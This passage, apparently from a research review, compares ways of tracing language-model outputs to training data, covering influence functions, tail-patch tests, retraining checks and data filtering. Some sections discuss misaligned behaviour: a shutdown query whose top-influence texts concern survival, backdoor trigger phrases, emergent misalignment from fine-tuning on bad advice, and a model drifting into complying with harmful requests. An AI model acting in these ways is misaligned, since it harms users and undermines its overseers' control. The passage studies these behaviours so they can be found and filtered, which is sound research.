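The comparison also covered a different part of the ranking from the one they later studied. Their small-network tests used 500 random training examples, and they describe the language test's set-up as similar. They then scanned at least ten million sequences per query and interpreted those with the highest scores. A method can rank 500 ordinary sequences well and still make mistakes among the few highest scores in ten million, where a sequence's position is most likely to be due to an error in the estimate.

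The study's most striking conclusions came from larger models. For the shutdown query, the 20 highest-ranked sequences for the 810-million-parameter model shared short strings of words with the query but had little to do with its meaning. The sequences ranked highest for the 52-billion-parameter model were about survival and loneliness, including a scene with the computer HAL from a science-fiction novel. The PBRF check on the smaller model can't confirm that such passages influenced the larger one. The largest model also required a further simplification of EK-FAC, which split each layer's curvature matrices into two blocks. On the 810-million-parameter model, this change altered the scores only slightly.

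Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they ultimately want to understand, and they expect it to miss large reorganisations of the model during training. A high correlation with the PBRF shows that EK-FAC accurately estimates the quantity it is designed to approximate, but not that removing a document and pretraining again would have the predicted effect.

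Retraining without individual sequences would be a difficult test even for a developer who could afford it, because the estimated effects are small. An influence of 1 in their units means that adding another copy of a sequence would raise the log-probability of the model's whole answer by 1, multiplying its probability by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries they plotted had a sequence above 1. An effect of 0.1 would change the probability by about 10 per cent, which differences between random seeds could easily hide.

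### One more training step

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced the attribution method TrackStar and a test that uses the large model itself. They pretrained a model with eight billion parameters on two passes through the English part of C4, a collection of web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. They then used TrackStar to search the entire collection for the sources of 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes, even after compression to about 65,000 numbers per passage.

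Their tail-patch test works as follows:

1. Start from the final checkpoint and keep the pretraining settings.
2. Take one training step on a single retrieved passage.
3. Measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Repeat this from the same checkpoint for each of the ten highest-ranked passages, and average over passages and queries.

They ran the test on C4 and on 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts in T-REx, a dataset that links sentences to the facts they state. The table shows tail-patch scores as rises in percentage points, along with each method's mean reciprocal rank (MRR) for finding text that states the fact. Gecko is a text-embedding model that ranks passages by similarity of meaning.

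| Method | C4: MRR | C4: tail-patch | T-REx: MRR | T-REx: tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.83 | 0.592 | 0.41 |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 0.54 | 0.620 | 0.31 |
| TRAK | Not reported | Not reported | 0.001 | −0.02 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 0.04 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 1.95 | 0.300 | 0.71 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11 | 0.365 | 0.90 |
| Sentences labelled as stating the fact | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.52 |

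BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding text that states the fact, but on C4 a training step on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer about two and a half times as much as a step on BM25's. Even the sentences labelled as correct sources in T-REx had a smaller effect than the passages TrackStar retrieved. This fits the FTRACE-TREX removal tests, where removing the texts that state a fact often had little effect on the model.

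TRAK's score on T-REx also depended heavily on the number of competing texts. Its MRR was 0.401 when Chang and colleagues gave it only 300 competing sentences per fact, as in the original FTRACE-TREX procedure, but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million. They attribute most of this failure to TRAK's output function and its lack of gradient scaling.

The tail-patch test has a built-in advantage for gradient methods. If the training step changes the parameters by $-\eta P\,\nabla_\theta L(z;\hat\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $P$ is the optimiser's scaling of each parameter, the change in the query loss is approximately

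$$-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(q;\hat\theta)^{\top}P\,\nabla_\theta L(z;\hat\theta).$$

This is a rescaled gradient dot product, which is close to what gradient methods compute. BM25, a text search method, doesn't use gradients. TrackStar's advantage over BM25 is therefore partly evidence that it can predict the effect of one gradient step, and weaker evidence that it can predict the result of a whole training run.

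This advantage doesn't guarantee a high score, however. The gradient dot product should do very well according to this formula, but it produced a rise of only 0.04 points. Chang and colleagues found that without scaling, the method often retrieved long, irrelevant passages with large gradients. They were somewhat surprised that scaling helped, and interpret it as removing noise. Scaling may also help because the optimiser limits the size of each step, so a passage with a huge gradient doesn't get a proportionately large update.

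The test may also give high scores to the wrong passages. One of TrackStar's top results for the answer "English" was a web page that contained several versions of the sentence "this entry is only available in English". A training step on such a page can make the model more likely to answer "English" to almost any question about languages. The page does affect the model, but few users would call it the source of a particular answer.

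Facts the model already predicts with high probability contribute little to the score. If a training step raises the log-odds of an answer by 0.1, its probability rises by about 2.5 percentage points from 50 per cent but by only 0.1 points from 99 per cent. Chang and colleagues suspect that a similar effect partly explains why TrackStar retrieved fewer supporting passages for facts that appear at least 10,000 times in C4 than for moderately common ones.

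Adding a passage also differs from removing one. In the earlier example of 50 documents that state the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, but an extra training step on one could still make the answer more likely. Only the C4 test searches the model's training data. The candidate sentences in the T-REx test were not the model's training set, so those results show which sentences would help the model now.

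### Could unlearning replace removal?

Training a model to unlearn a document seems closer to removing the document from the training data than training on it again does. The usual technique is gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the document, with an added penalty to protect the model's other abilities. If the model then stopped giving the answer traced to the document, we might conclude that the document was responsible for it.

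Unlearning can exaggerate a document's importance. Gradient ascent on one of 50 documents that state a fact could make the model forget the fact completely, although a model retrained without that document would still learn it from the other 49. Gradient ascent may also damage unrelated knowledge.

Language researchers have used unlearning for a different purpose, to compute attribution scores. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz and colleagues describe a method called DABGO, which starts from the query rather than the training documents. They make two copies of the model, train one towards a sentence the model wrote and the other away from it, and rank the training examples by how much their loss differs between the two copies.

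The DABGO evaluation used GPT-2-style models and a version of the tail-patch test. This version takes one training step on the top-ranked examples together and measures the absolute change in the sentence's probability as a percentage of its original value. With the three highest-ranked examples, the change was 101 per cent for DABGO, 83 per cent with only the copy trained away from the sentence, and 23 per cent with only the copy trained towards it. Unlearning alone therefore produces most of DABGO's effect on this test, but these results don't show that unlearning could replace retraining as a test.

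DABGO is even more closely connected to the tail-patch test than TrackStar is. To first order, a step on the query changes the loss on a training example by the same amount as a step on that example changes the loss on the query. DABGO measures the first effect and the tail-patch test measures the second, though the two scale gradients differently. A high tail-patch score is therefore weak evidence that DABGO finds the data that shaped the model.

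BM25 and TrackStar compared very differently in the same experiment. The table shows the absolute change, in per cent, after a training step on the top ten examples. One model was trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia text and the other on two million tokens from Project Gutenberg, an archive of mostly older books.

| Method | Wikipedia | Gutenberg |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 8.8 | 50.0 |
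| TrackStar | 8.9 | 56.2 |
| BM25 | 57.0 | 103.0 |
| Gecko | 29.9 | 215.8 |
| DABGO | 77.7 | 355.1 |

TrackStar did no better than random choice on Wikipedia, although it had clearly beaten BM25 on C4. Berdoz and colleagues left out the part of TrackStar that adapts to the type of query, but this probably isn't the main reason, because gradient cosine did nearly as well as TrackStar on C4 without that correction. Their models were also far smaller, and their queries were whole sentences written by the model instead of short factual answers. They also scored examples by absolute change, which gives credit for examples that make the sentence less likely. It is unknown which of these differences matters most, but the reversal shows that tail-patch results depend heavily on the details of the test.

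### Small models trained from scratch

Researchers can pretrain a small model many times, so they can compare a tail-patch test with real retraining. In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, Li, Le and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small on WikiText-103, divided into 232,585 sequences of 512 tokens. They trained 100 more models from scratch on random halves of the data and computed the LDS for 487 held-out sequences. For the tail-patch test, they took one training step on a single batch of the 128 highest-ranked training sequences.

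| Method | LDS | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.151 | 5.54 |
| TRAK | 0.127 | 7.77 |
| LoGRA | 0.114 | 6.34 |
| TracIn | 0.063 | 4.66 |
| Random sequences | Not applicable | 0.39 |

LoGRA is an attribution method that compresses gradients layer by layer. All four methods found sequences that helped far more than random ones, and TracIn came last on both tests. But TRAK had the highest tail-patch score, so a researcher who could run only that test would have chosen it over EK-FAC, which had the highest LDS but only the third-highest tail-patch score.

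The LDS depends on the total effect of about 116,000 sequences in each random half, while the tail-patch test uses only the top 128. TRAK could therefore be better at finding the most helpful sequences and worse at estimating the small effects of all the others. Removing the top 128 sequences for some queries and retraining would show whether TRAK's advantage on the tail-patch test is real or an artifact of the test.

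The two tests agreed more on whether a change improved a method. Li and colleagues proposed giving each layer its own weight in the attribution score, and learned the weights without using the retrained models. The weighting raised both scores for all four methods. EK-FAC's LDS rose from 0.151 to 0.183 and its tail-patch score from 5.54 to 6.09. TRAK's LDS rose from 0.127 to 0.146, but its tail-patch score rose only from 7.77 to 7.88. The tail-patch test may therefore be more useful for checking whether a change helps a method than for choosing between methods.

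The LDS values are much lower than those for fine-tuned GPT-2, possibly in part because of training noise. Li and colleagues describe training one model per subset, and the noise-to-signal ratio for language models trained from scratch is unknown. An LDS of 0.15 from single runs would correspond to about 0.32 without noise if that ratio were as high as the median for CIFAR-10, but only about 0.18 if it were as low as for fine-tuned GPT-2.

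Berdoz and colleagues ran their removal test on the Gutenberg model. For each of four sentences (or five, according to a chart caption), they removed up to 100 top-ranked examples and retrained the model from scratch each time. Removing the examples DABGO chose consistently raised the loss on these sentences more than removing those chosen by BM25, TrackStar or Gecko. The researchers take this as support for their tail-patch test, which had also ranked DABGO first on Gutenberg with ten or more examples.

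With so few sentences, one or two unusual cases could decide the result. The overlap between training examples is another problem. Each example was a window of 256 tokens, and a new window began every 128 tokens, so most of the text appeared in two examples. When one window was removed, its two halves usually remained in the neighbouring windows. A method that picked several neighbouring windows would remove a passage completely, while a method that picked scattered windows would leave almost all of the text in the training set. Removing whole passages would make the comparison fairer.

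WikiText-103 is the largest corpus on which these experiments repeated pretraining to test attribution scores. *LoRIF* used it with 500 retrained GPT-2 models. Chang and colleagues studied a model with eight billion parameters, about 65 times as many as GPT-2, and C4 has more than 1,300 times as many tokens as WikiText-103. Quirke and colleagues did retrain a seven-billion-parameter model, but only by repeating its fine-tuning.

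### Smaller models as stand-ins

Results from small models are evidence about large ones only if both respond to training data in the same way. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this in *Small-to-Large Generalization* by pretraining language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets. Six datasets each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, and the other four came from methods for selecting training data. They measured each model's loss on six test sets and checked whether the datasets that gave a small model lower loss also did so for the largest one.

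On most test sets, the losses of models with 57 million parameters rose and fell closely with those of the 760-million-parameter models, although the small models took 175 times less compute to train. This was true even on tasks where the small models did no better than guessing. The smallest models, which took 370 times less compute, also followed the large models well on four of the six test sets. They followed them less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test whether a model can answer factual questions.

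These changes to the training data were very large: replacing Wikipedia with another source changes every document, while an attribution test may remove a few dozen. Wikipedia could be good training data for both a small and a large model even if they learn a particular fact from different articles. The two models' losses also matched less reliably on individual test items than on averages over a whole test set. They moved together for most items on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, but the match was weaker on SQuAD. The weaker results are more relevant to attribution, which usually concerns one answer at a time, and often a fact.

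Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution scores from small models, but only on images. They computed TRAK scores with networks of different widths and used them to predict the outputs of the largest network after retraining. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when they used networks 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, the scores became much worse only when the networks were more than 1,000 times smaller.

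Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, ran a similar test on language. They studied the case of an outsider who can see the training data but not the model, such as a writer who wants to know how much a company's model depends on their work. They computed TRAK scores on several stand-in models and tested them against 50 GPT-2 models fine-tuned on random subsets of WikiText-2.

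| Model used to compute the scores | Parameters | LDS for GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.169 |
| DistilGPT2 | 82 million | 0.165 |
| TinyStories-GPT2-3M | 3.7 million | 0.104 |

For practical purposes, the smaller DistilGPT2 was as good a source of attribution scores for GPT-2 as GPT-2 itself. Even a model with 3 per cent of the parameters kept about 60 per cent of the LDS. Training the stand-ins to imitate GPT-2's outputs made almost no difference, so two models' outputs can become more similar without their gradients responding more similarly to the training data. Architecture mattered more in the image experiments. When the target was a ResNet-9, scores from a ResNet-18 had an LDS of 0.10, compared with 0.32 for scores from another ResNet-9.

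The small loss from using DistilGPT2 as a stand-in is not very impressive, because TRAK was not very accurate and a stand-in can easily match an LDS of 0.17. It would probably do much worse at matching MAGIC, whose near-perfect scores depend on the exact training run.

Zhang and colleagues also computed TRAK scores on the original GPT-2, before any training on WikiText-2, and got an LDS of 0.182. Scores from the fine-tuned model got 0.161 in the same comparison, so the original model's scores predicted the effects of the fine-tuning examples at least as well. TRAK's scores therefore probably reflected mainly how the pretrained model relates one text to another, and very little of what happened during fine-tuning.

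That makes stand-ins convenient for this kind of fine-tuning, but pretraining is harder because it doesn't start from a model that already handles language well, and the relevant training data may change as models grow. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's top passages were more likely to state the fact being traced when the model was larger or had trained on more tokens. If larger models do learn more from such passages, a small stand-in would underestimate their influence. But TrackStar might just work better on larger models, and it is hard to tell which explanation is right without retraining models of several sizes.

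## Does success in data selection or filtering show that attribution is accurate?

Success in data selection or filtering is usually weak evidence that attribution is accurate, because the scores may only reflect which texts are well written or which discuss crime. The best applied evidence comes from experiments in which every training example is harmful, so recognising harmful text isn't enough to succeed.

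Testing attribution methods on tasks such as data selection and filtering is still worthwhile because, as Jiao and colleagues point out, even the LDS doesn't fully measure how useful a method is in practice.

### Useful scores and accurate scores

Training on the web pages that a classifier rates highest for educational value may produce a good model. But the classifier gives each page the same rating whatever the query, so it would list the same causes for every answer the model wrote. A selection test can't detect this failure because it measures average performance over many questions.

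Accurate scores can also lead to a poor selection. Suppose documents A and B state the same fact, and adding one or both of them lowers the loss by 1.0. Document C covers something else and lowers the loss by 0.6. A method that estimates every individual effect perfectly will rank A and B highest, so a developer who picks the top two lowers the loss by 1.0. Choosing A and C would have lowered it by 1.6. A selection rule that favours variety might have chosen A and C from the same scores.

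### Choosing pretraining data

Jiao and colleagues designed their DATE-LM benchmark to keep the scores and the rule apart. It has three stages:

1. The method scores every training example against a set of reference examples.
2. A fixed rule turns the scores into a subset of the data.
3. The experimenter trains a model on the subset, or compares the subset with known labels.

A new method supplies only the scores, and the other stages stay the same.

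The pretraining test used a one-billion-parameter model trained on FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web text, and saved after 10,000 and 30,000 steps. Each method chose 100,000 text sequences from a pool of one million, and the saved model was trained on them for another 200 steps. The reference set was LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The final result was the model's average accuracy on seven other tests of knowledge and reasoning.

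The selection rule adds random noise $g_i$ to each normalised score $s_i$ and keeps the examples with the highest values of

$$\frac{s_i}{T}+g_i .$$

This is almost the same as taking the top of the ranking when the temperature $T$ is low, and close to random choice when $T$ is high.

| Method | Accuracy from 10,000 steps | Accuracy from 30,000 steps | Compute (random = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 46.73 | 49.83 | 1 |
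| BM25 | 47.49 | 50.26 | 1 |
| Representation similarity | 47.54 | 50.23 | 4.3 |
| Gradient cosine | 47.56 | 50.26 | 11 |
| MATES | 47.76 | 50.13 | 1.13 |
| Educational-quality classifier | 47.73 | 50.63 | 1.07 |
| Measured one-step effects | Not reported | 50.36 | Far above 1 |

MATES trains a small model to predict how much one training step on an example would change the loss on the reference set. The last row uses the measured changes instead of the small model's predictions.

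According to Jiao and colleagues, repeating a run with another seed changes the average accuracy by at most about 0.1. The gain of 0.43 points from gradient cosine at 30,000 steps is therefore probably real. However, BM25 produced the same gain without using the model, and representation similarity gained only 0.03 points less.

The most informative result comes from selecting data by its measured one-step effects. These measurements contain no attribution error, at least for a single step, yet training on the selected data gave a score only 0.10 points above BM25's and 0.27 points below the classifier's. A method that predicted these effects perfectly would still have scored below the classifier. The reason may be that effects on LAMBADA don't predict results on the seven tests well, or that the effect of one step doesn't predict the effect of 200 well. The choice of tests probably also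 helped the classifier. Four of the seven consist of science questions like those in school exams, and those four account for about three quarters of its lead over gradient cosine.

The results also depend on the temperature. Jiao and colleagues tried four temperatures for each method and reported the best result. At a badly chosen temperature, an attribution method could do worse than random selection. The best temperature for attribution methods was also higher at 10,000 steps than at 30,000. Random selection has no temperature to tune, so every other method had four chances to beat it. If the temperature made no difference and results varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of four would be about 0.1 points too high on average. This bias is too small to explain the gains over random selection, but it is as large as many of the gaps between methods.

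Gradient cosine takes 11 times as much compute as random selection because it needs a gradient for every sequence in the pool. With the same compute, the developer could have trained on the whole pool once instead. Computing the gradients might still be worthwhile if the developer could reuse them for several targets.

### Choosing fine-tuning data

For fine-tuning, each method chose 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples to improve Llama-3.1-8B on one target test. The targets were MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks). RDS+ is a version of representation similarity that averages the activations of all tokens, weighted by position.

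| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, range of three draws | 59.4–60.9 | 59.1–60.1 | 65.3–66.3 |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| Representation similarity | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| Gradient cosine | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

On MMLU, LESS matched the random average of 60.2, while RDS+ beat that average by about two points. Neither gradient method beat the best random draw on any of the three tests. But the three random draws differed by 1.5 points on MMLU, and each of the other methods has only one result per test, so a one-point gap is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

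These results count against using gradient scores to choose instruction data in this setting, but they aren't strong evidence that the scores are inaccurate. All the methods got between 57.8 and 60.2 on GSM8K, so the choice of examples barely seemed to matter. When careful and random selection give nearly the same result, a test can't distinguish accurate gradient scores from inaccurate ones.

### Finding unsafe examples

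DATE-LM's filtering task mixes fewer than 100 unsafe conversations into 10,000 ordinary ones. Each method ranks the training examples by their attribution scores for other unsafe conversations from the same source. The ranking is evaluated by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every ordinary one. A random ranking scores below 0.01.

A harder version adds about 100 safe refusals, in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant declines. The table shows averages over three sources of unsafe conversations. The attribution scores and representation similarity come from Llama-3.1-8B. WildGuard and Llama Guard are separate language models trained to recognise harmful content.

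| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |

Refusals resemble unsafe conversations in topic and style, which explains why representation similarity doesn't separate the two well. Gradient methods should do better, because training on a refusal should make a harmful answer less likely and so give the refusal a score of the opposite sign. The gradient methods' drop in performance is therefore more worrying as evidence about attribution. But Jiao and colleagues didn't retrain without the refusals to confirm that the refusals make harmful answers less likely.

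The choice of query matters even more. On JailbreakBench, one of the three sources, gradient cosine scored a perfect 1.000 with Pythia-1B when the queries were labelled unsafe examples. When the queries were the model's own unsafe answers, it scored 0.003, which is no better than chance. Jiao and colleagues attribute the low score to noise in the gradients of model-written answers, and use the labelled examples because they give more consistent comparisons. But attribution is meant to explain what a model wrote, and the perfect score may mostly show that gradients can be used to identify text from the same collection.

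### Removing the flagged examples

Jiao and colleagues also removed each method's 30 highest-ranked examples and retrained the model on data without refusals. GPT-4o rated the retrained models' answers to harmful prompts from one to five. The table shows the percentage of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that received the worst rating.

| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest-response | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
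| Everything | 40.7 | 86.0 | 60.0 |
| Without LESS's top 30 | 22.7 | 72.0 | 55.3 |
| Without WildGuard's top 30 | 27.3 | 86.0 | 58.7 |
| Without representation similarity's top 30 | 29.3 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Without any unsafe examples | 32.0 | 62.0 | 56.0 |

Across three models and three sources of unsafe data, LESS produced a lower percentage than WildGuard, representation similarity and a gradient-based detector called GradSafe in all nine cases. Chance alone would rarely produce such a consistent result. WildGuard was better on average at detecting unsafe examples, so LESS's advantage after retraining suggests that it found the examples that had more effect on the models.

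But the individual numbers are very noisy. On ToxicChat, removing 30 of the 97 unsafe examples apparently made the model safer than removing all 97. On JailbreakBench, removing the examples chosen by representation similarity made the model 14 points less safe, even though nearly all of them must have been unsafe. Each result averages five rounds of generated answers, which doesn't reduce the noise from training. LESS also had a less consistent lead on GPT-4o's average rating, where it was best or tied for best in six of the nine cases. The experiment didn't test random removal for comparison.

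### Does finding labelled examples test influence?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They compared representation similarity with three gradient methods: a plain dot product, LiSSA, and DataInf, which is a fast approximation for models fine-tuned with LoRA adapters. For Llama-2-7B, the table shows how often the top-ranked training example had the expected label.

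| Task | Three gradient methods | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, 20 of 40 examples | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmful answers, 20 of 250 examples | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| Five emotions | 26.7–33.2% | 88.5% |
| Ten grammatical transformations | 14.0–39.0% | 100% |
| Ten kinds of arithmetic problem | 98.0–99.0% | 100% |
| Hidden trigger phrases, one trigger | 72.0–73.0% | 100% |
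| Hidden trigger phrases, five triggers | 26.0–42.6% | 100% |

When 20 of the 250 examples were harmful, a random ranking would have put a harmful one first 8 per cent of the time. All three gradient methods did worse than that, so certain benign examples must have come first repeatedly. These probably had unusually large gradients, since none of the three methods scales gradients to equal length. In DATE-LM, methods that use scaled gradients generally found more unsafe examples, which supports this explanation. The results of Li and colleagues are therefore stronger evidence against unscaled gradients than against influence functions in general. On another model, Mistral-7B, representation similarity's first result was right 96 per cent of the time, but its top 20 contained only 16 per cent of the harmful examples.

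Whether a label is a good proxy for influence depends on the task. The 20 harmful examples clearly mattered as a group. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 0.5 per cent of test prompts after fine-tuning on benign data alone, and to 90.5 per cent when the data also included them. But if any 15 of them would have had the same effect, a method would be right to give each one a tiny score.

The evidence for the emotion labels is weaker. A sentence labelled "sadness" can help a model learn to distinguish sadness from joy, so it may strongly affect a prediction of joy. The training pair about Christopher Reeve's accident had this kind of effect in the tests of SOURCE.

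Li and colleagues went beyond labels by fine-tuning models on the examples each method ranked highest. On the emotion and grammar tasks, examples chosen by representation similarity produced more accurate models than those chosen by gradient methods. On arithmetic, models trained on any method's selection did about as well as models trained on the full set. The emotion and grammar results are better evidence than labels that the gradient methods chose worse data, but part of the gap could exist because the same few examples topped their lists for most queries, which would have left little variety in the selected training set.

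They propose three causes for the failures. One is that the curvature correction hardly does anything. In a direction with curvature $h$, the damped inverse Hessian multiplies a gradient by

$$\frac{1}{h+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the damping. If $h$ is much smaller than $\lambda$, this is close to $1/\lambda$, and the method becomes a gradient dot product. Li and colleagues argue that this happens because the loss is flat in most directions. But training gradients tend to lie in the few directions that are curved. If $h=9\lambda$ in one of those, the correction shrinks that part of the gradient to a tenth of its size relative to the flat directions. Flatness in most directions therefore isn't enough to make the correction useless. Heavy damping would be, and it could explain why the three gradient methods gave such similar results.

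Another proposed cause is that training may not have converged. During fine-tuning, the gradient methods had low and unstable accuracy, while representation similarity remained highly accurate. This fits a known problem with the influence formula, which assumes training has reached a minimum.

Finally, changes in parameters may not match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on benign data and on harmful data moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data changed how often the model gave harmful answers. This is weak evidence against influence functions, because their scores depend on the direction the parameters move as well as the distance.

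### When every example is harmful

Emergent misalignment is a harder test for classifiers. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving wrong medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution*, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) traced such behaviour to training examples, removed them and retrained the model. According to Quirke and colleagues, this reduced the misalignment as much as filtering with WildGuard did, and in some cases more.

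The query in this kind of experiment is a tendency and not a fixed text. The experimenter samples several answers $y_k$ to a question $x$, and another language model gives each a score $r_k$. The query gradient is then a weighted sum:

$$\sum_k (r_k-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(y_k\mid x).$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average score for that question. Answers above and below the average get weights of opposite sign, so features that all the answers share, such as being in English, largely cancel out.

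In a follow-up, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and trained 12 models for each filtering experiment. Without filtering, about 45 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing a random 20 per cent of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the 20 per cent that EK-FAC ranked as most influential lowered the rate to about 40 per cent, and removing the least influential 20 per cent raised it to almost 55 per cent. Removing the examples that WildGuard rated most harmful had no significant effect, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47 per cent.

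They also tested the whole ranking by dividing the examples into ten equal groups and training on one group at a time. Misalignment rose with predicted influence, although not at every step. It was about 20 percentage points above the random baseline for the top group and about 20 points below it for the bottom group.

When the training data contained equal amounts of good and bad advice, detecting bad examples more accurately did not mean finding more influential ones. WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98 per cent of the time, compared with 91.7 per cent for EK-FAC, so an evaluation based on labels would have chosen WildGuard. Yet filtering with EK-FAC changed the model's behaviour at least as much.

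The scores also depended on the model. Scores computed on Qwen or Llama models were generally less effective for filtering OLMo's data than OLMo's own scores. On career and education advice, the influence rankings of two different models were sometimes negatively correlated, while those from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. A fixed property of the text, such as how harmful it sounds, can't explain the differences between models.

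WildGuard wasn't built to grade examples that are all harmful, and Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that there could be better harmfulness baselines. But a language model that rated the examples on properties such as wrongness and overconfidence also did worse than EK-FAC. Part of the effect may come from how well each example teaches the narrow task. When Paulo and colleagues trained only on the least influential 20 per cent, the share of bad answers to career questions fell from about 95 per cent to just under 80. The experiments therefore show that the ranking contains causal information, but not that the predicted effects are the right size.

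Simpler methods can do well when the data mixes good and bad examples. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) filtered four datasets that were half benign and half misaligned. The best method computed influence on a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait such as "evil", rather than on particular answers. A shortcut that only measures how far each training example's activations point in that direction was comparable to influence functions in many settings. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds. The shortcut ignores how training on an example would change the model, so this is another case where a method was useful without estimating influence.

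### When filtering fails

Attribution did much worse when Rosser and Lee tested a similar mixture in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They combined 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, removed half of the data and retrained.

| Method used to choose the 6,000 removals | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
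| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation-based attribution | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe (a simple classifier of activations) | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

Removing half the data lets a perfect detector remove every risky example, which favors a judge that reads the text. But the number of risky examples removed can't fully explain the results, because activation-based attribution removed fewer than EK-FAC and still halved the rate of misaligned answers. The risky examples differed in their effects, and in this test EK-FAC wasn't good at finding the ones that mattered.

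Rosser and Lee then tried to remove ordinary habits that OLMo 3 7B shows after instruction training, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned the model on 25,000 examples and removed the 10 or 25 per cent that each method ranked highest. For most habits, no method did better than random removal, but filtering did reduce refusals of harmful requests.

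This could happen even if the attribution scores were accurate. A habit might depend a little on each of the 25,000 examples, or the model might already have had it and any instruction data would bring it out. In either case, an accurate method would predict that removing 10 per cent of the examples changes very little. Two results support this explanation. Training only on programming problems also produced most of the habits, but not refusal. When Rosser and Lee deleted all the bold formatting from the training data, the retrained model used bold in as many answers as before. To find out whether EK-FAC was accurate here, they would have had to compare the size of the change it predicted with the change they measured.

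Filtering has reduced at least one undesirable behaviour that nobody planted. *In-the-Wild Model Organisms* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied a version of OLMo 2 that began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused while being trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Xiao and Aranguri compared the change in activations on test prompts with the change for each training pair, and flagged the closest matches. Removing the flagged data and retraining significantly reduced the behaviour, according to Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*.

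### What a convincing applied test needs

An attribution method should be compared with the best simple alternative for the task. In these experiments, that alternative was an educational-quality classifier for pretraining data, RDS+ for instruction data, and a harmful-content classifier or a language-model judge for filtering.

Each method should also have the same total compute, including scoring. If a method uses 11 times as much compute as random selection, its model should have to beat one trained on random data for 11 times as long. This requirement matters more for claims that a method is useful than for claims that it is accurate.

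Every method should use the same selection rule. If the rule has a setting such as temperature, experimenters should tune it on questions not used in the final comparison, with the same number of attempts for every method.

Repeated training runs matter most when the differences between methods are small. Suppose the share of misaligned answers varies between runs with a standard deviation of five percentage points. With one run per method, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about seven points, so a real difference of five points could not be distinguished from chance. With the 12 runs that Paulo and colleagues used, the standard error falls to about two points.

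A better final model shows only that the selected data was better. To test attribution, experimenters can compare examples with the same label, remove data from both ends of the ranking, and check whether another model's scores work equally well. They can also record the predicted change before retraining and compare it with the result, which would make a filtering experiment a direct test of accuracy with almost no extra work.
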